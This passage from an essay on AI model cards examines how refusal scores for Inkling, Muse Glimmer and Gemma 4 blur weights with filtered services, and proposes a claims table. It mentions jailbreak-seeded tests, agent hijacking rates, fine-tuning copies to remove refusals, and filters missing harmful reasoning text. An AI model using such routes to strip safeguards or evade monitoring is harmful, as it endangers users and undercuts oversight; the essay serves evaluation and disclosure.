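Inkling's card is less explicit. Willison remarked that it was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Apart from the two FORTRESS scores, Thinking Machines Lab gives one safety score, 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a public test of responses to harmful requests. The card doesn't mention a filter, so readers have to infer that all three scores describe the weights. They also can't tell whether the scores come from the full-size or the compressed version.

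The 98.6% is of limited use for comparing models. All nine models in the card's comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, while their scores on the adversarial half of FORTRESS ranged from 36.0% to 96.0%. OpenAI also reports StrongREJECT results for gpt-oss, but it inserted known jailbreaks into its own prompts and judged the answers by its own policies. StrongREJECT scores in different cards may therefore measure different things.

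The card describes Llama Guard as "compatible" with Inkling, but an operator can infer from this only that the two can run together. The card has no result for the pair, so the operator doesn't know how many harmful answers Llama Guard would stop or how many harmless requests it would block.

Llama Guard may not accept all the inputs that Inkling does, which are text, images and audio. The card does not specify a version of Llama Guard, but Llama Guard 4 evaluates images and text, according to Hugging Face (2025). An operator using that version would probably have to transcribe spoken requests before screening them, and transcription errors could cause additional misses and false positives.

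The pair's performance would depend on how many of the same prompts they both refuse. Suppose Llama Guard blocked 10% of the harmless prompts in FORTRESS. Inkling seems to answer 95.9% of them by itself. With the filter in front, it could answer anywhere from 85.9%, if Llama Guard blocked none of the prompts that Inkling would have refused, to 90%, if it blocked all of those.

Thinking Machines Lab appears to have suitable prompts for such a test. The company built a set of harmful prompts paired with benign look-alikes, covering 17 languages and all three kinds of input. It reports only that the results for Inkling and Inkling-Small were in line with other open-weight models. Rerunning the text and image prompts with Llama Guard on would supply both missing rates.

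Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) has the same gap and nearly identical wording about Llama Guard. Inkling-Small scored 71.6% on the adversarial half of FORTRESS, 6.4 points below Inkling, and 96.9% on the harmless half. A business that runs Inkling-Small may need a filter more than a business that runs Inkling, but the card gives it no more information about how well a filter would work.

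### Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 for people who want to run AI agents on their own computers. Its smallest version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In the model card, on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta strongly recommends deploying the model as part of a system with additional guardrails.

Meta writes that it tested systems made up of Muse Glimmer and "those safeguards", which filtered requests and answers. Meta apparently did the work that Thinking Machines Lab left to operators, but the card never names the safeguards and gives no results for the systems. The two safety benchmarks in the card measure how the model handles private information and how often attackers can hijack it when it works as an agent (28.4% of attempts succeeded). Neither measures how often the model refuses harmful or harmless requests.

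Meta built Muse Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate Muse Spark, a larger closed model. Meta tested Muse Glimmer directly on chemistry and biology, but for cyber and loss-of-control risks it inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark 1.0 had received that rating and Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker.

That inference is reasonable if the ratings measure ability, since a weaker model can usually do less, but not if they measure willingness. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says Muse Spark had the lowest compliance with cyber misuse among similar models. Muse Glimmer might not have inherited that caution, and anyone who downloads it can try to train it to comply. The card reports no test of a copy modified this way.

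Meta found that compression lowers the smallest version's accuracy by about 1.0% on average across 15 common benchmarks, but the card does not report whether the compressed versions refuse as often as the original. A weight-level claim should therefore name the exact file tested. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by compressing most of the weights during the later stages of training, so the models it trained to refuse were already in the released format.

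A developer needs only a few words to show that its safety results concern the model itself. According to *Gemma 4*, a third-party summary of the model's release, Google ran its safety tests with "no filters". The summary also describes unjustified refusals as low, but a rate would be more useful to an operator. The card on Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* page describes built-in support for system prompts. The homework company could use a system prompt to restrict the model to schoolwork, but would then have to test that restriction itself.

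### How the claims get mixed

A hosted service's page can repeat a score that was measured on the weights. NVIDIA's page for its hosted copy of Inkling repeats the 98.6% on StrongREJECT but omits both FORTRESS scores, including the much lower 78.0%. NVIDIA names no filter and advises customers to add their own safeguards. If it does run a filter, its service may refuse more requests, including harmless ones, than Thinking Machines Lab's tests suggest. NVIDIA also gives 73.3% for an image benchmark, while Thinking Machines Lab's card gives 73.5%. The difference is trivial, but it shows why a copied safety score should come with a version and a date.

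The reverse is more serious for people who download a model. A developer could test its own API with the filters on and publish the result beside a download link. Mistral's 96.6% for Large 4 may or may not have been measured this way. If it was, a business that downloaded the weights because of that figure would find out only by rerunning the tests, or when its customers began to receive harmful answers.

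Readers can also mistake a filter that a developer recommends for one that is already in place. In one sentence, Thinking Machines Lab describes Inkling's remaining risks and says that several layers of defence are the best way to address them. That is sound advice, but a hurried reader could think the download includes a filter. The company's conclusion that Inkling adds no material risk does not seem to depend on Llama Guard, since it also tested copies trained to comply with harmful requests. If a developer's case for releasing a model did depend on a filter, the card would have to name whoever had agreed to run it.

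Comparisons can also mix the two kinds of claim, as when Fable 5, probably tested with its filters on, appears beside Inkling's bare weights. Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling's developer, may not have run every test itself, since NVIDIA's page attributes Inkling's comparison scores to an "r/acc leaderboard" generated on 14 July 2026. The lab could still add a note to the closed models' columns stating how the testers accessed each model and that its filters were unknown.

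### A claims table with four rows

A short table could keep these claims separate. The one below is a proposal, not an existing standard. The first two rows cover weight-level claims, one about the released model and one about deliberately tampered-with copies. The third covers the model with a filter that the developer names and other operators can install. The last covers the service the developer runs itself.

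The final column states what would make a result out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, design, tools or release method. Operators need similar warnings because they can change a lot without telling the developer.

The entries for Inkling come from its model card and from Thinking Machines Lab's account of how it assessed the release. Higher percentage scores are better.

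| Claim about | Evidence | Harmful-request result | Harmless-request result | Who must maintain the safeguard | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as released | The company's own tests and four outside testers; the card mentions no filter | 78.0% on FORTRESS Adversarial, 98.6% on StrongREJECT | 95.9% on FORTRESS Benign | Nobody; refusal training is in every unmodified copy | Any change to the weights |
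| Weights after adversarial modification | The company trained copies to comply and tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks | No new uplift, according to the company; scores not reported | Not reported | Nobody can; the training aimed to remove the refusals | A modification that makes the model more dangerous than the tested copies |
| Weights plus a named filter | None reported; the company calls Llama Guard compatible | Not reported | Not reported | Each operator | Removing the filter, or changing the model, filter version, policy or threshold |
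| The developer's hosted service (Tinker) | No test of a filtered service reported; the company says a provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access | Not reported | Not reported | Thinking Machines Lab | A change to the service's safeguards, or a customer's fine-tuning |

Only the released weights have scores. "Not reported" covers both tests that nobody ran and results that nobody published, so the missing scores don't show that Inkling is unsafe or that Thinking Machines Lab did no other tests. The furniture shop, which would put Llama Guard in front of Inkling, can see at once that it has no figures for that combination. To learn this from the card, it would have to read all of it and notice what was missing.

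If the shop also fine-tuned Inkling on its catalogue before adding the filter, none of the four rows would describe its chatbot, and the shop would have to run its own tests on harmful and harmless requests. Thinking Machines Lab already asks developers to evaluate Inkling for their own use, language and customers, and the table would give them a starting point.

Even an operator that leaves the weights alone should check the test settings. Thinking Machines Lab ran its tests with Inkling's reasoning effort set to 0.99. Someone who chose a lower setting to save money could not assume the same refusal rates. The first row could therefore begin with a sentence like this one, which Thinking Machines Lab has not written:

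> We tested the full-size Inkling weights at effort 0.99, with no system prompt and no filter.

If the sentence is false, the company can correct whichever part is wrong. Either way, customers would no longer have to guess what the 98.6% describes.

A row about a filter needs more detail than fits in a table cell. The developer could link the row to a record like Northgate's, with the filter's version, policy and threshold, and could run the same prompts without the filter to show how much difference it makes. Tse and colleagues also want cards to disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, whether the monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. Users of Muse Glimmer, for example, can shorten its reasoning but cannot switch it off, so a filter that checks only its answers would miss harmful text in the reasoning.

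OpenAI could fill in more of the table for gpt-oss. The first row would have results for harmful requests but none for harmless ones. The second would have measured results for copies fine-tuned for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI would write "not offered" in the last row because it does not host the model itself. A card should not use a dash for both "not offered" and "not reported", because they mean different things.

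### Is the table practical?

Operators can combine a model with far more filters than any developer could test. Four guard models, each with five policies and three thresholds, make 60 combinations, and a new version of the model would double the number of tests. But a developer would need a row only for each combination it recommends or makes a claim about. Thinking Machines Lab could test one version of Llama Guard with its standard policy and leave the other combinations to operators.

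One tested combination would help even operators who choose a different filter. It would also help the shop check its setup: if it installed the same version of Llama Guard and got a much higher miss rate on the same prompts, it would know to look for a mistake. But operators might treat the tested filter as suitable for every purpose, including use in languages the developer never tried. The developer can reduce this risk by listing the languages and subjects the test covered.

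Some developers may worry that publishing the figures would help attackers. An attacker could learn from a high harmful-answer rate after tampering that tampering works, but this is already well known for most open-weight models. OpenAI published its scores for the tampered copies of gpt-oss but did not release the copies. It shared non-public details of the training data and methods with a small group of outside reviewers. Other developers could do the same.

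The worry is more justified for a hosted service with a private filter, because attackers could use a published miss rate for each subject to decide where to concentrate. The host could instead share the breakdown only in confidence, as Northgate might with its threshold. Customers who saw only the overall rates would then have to trust, with no way to check, that no important subject had a much higher miss rate.

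Cost is the main obstacle for a small developer. Writing "not reported" costs nothing, and a developer that already tests its model on harmful requests can add a few hundred harmless ones fairly cheaply. The row on tampering can cost much more to fill in, and few small companies could repeat OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues would accept simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. A small developer might train one copy of its model to comply with harmful requests, test it, and state how little effort that took.

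Small developers can also learn from the reviews that larger ones pay for. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its tampering tests. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One recommendation was to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI published the main recommendations, including three urgent ones it rejected, along with its responses, so other developers can use them.

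A harder problem is that a developer that honestly writes "not reported" six times may look more careless than one that publishes no table. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models without evaluations comparable to a competitor's. It points out that without a universal standard, outsiders can only take a developer's word that a release is safe. A download platform could help by showing the same four rows for every large model, blank until the developer fills them in, so that a developer could not look better by leaving the table out.

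Many users will never see the table. Hugging Face's page for the compressed Muse Glimmer recorded 136,783 downloads in a month. The page includes commands that download and start the model in one step, and someone who copies one from a forum doesn't have to open the card. The table would mainly help people who choose models for others, such as hosts and companies that build products, because one careful reader there can affect thousands of users. Developers could also publish the entries in machine-readable form, so that a program for running models could display the warning "no filter included" when it starts.

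Xu and colleagues found that licence restrictions often vanish from the pages of modified models, and a claims table could vanish too. Dropping the safety scores would often be appropriate. If someone fine-tunes Inkling on medical texts, the 98.6% no longer describes the result, and the new page should list the score as "not reported" until somebody runs the test again. But the warning that people can remove Inkling's refusals probably applies to the medical version too, so the row on tampering should stay on the page unless new tests show otherwise.
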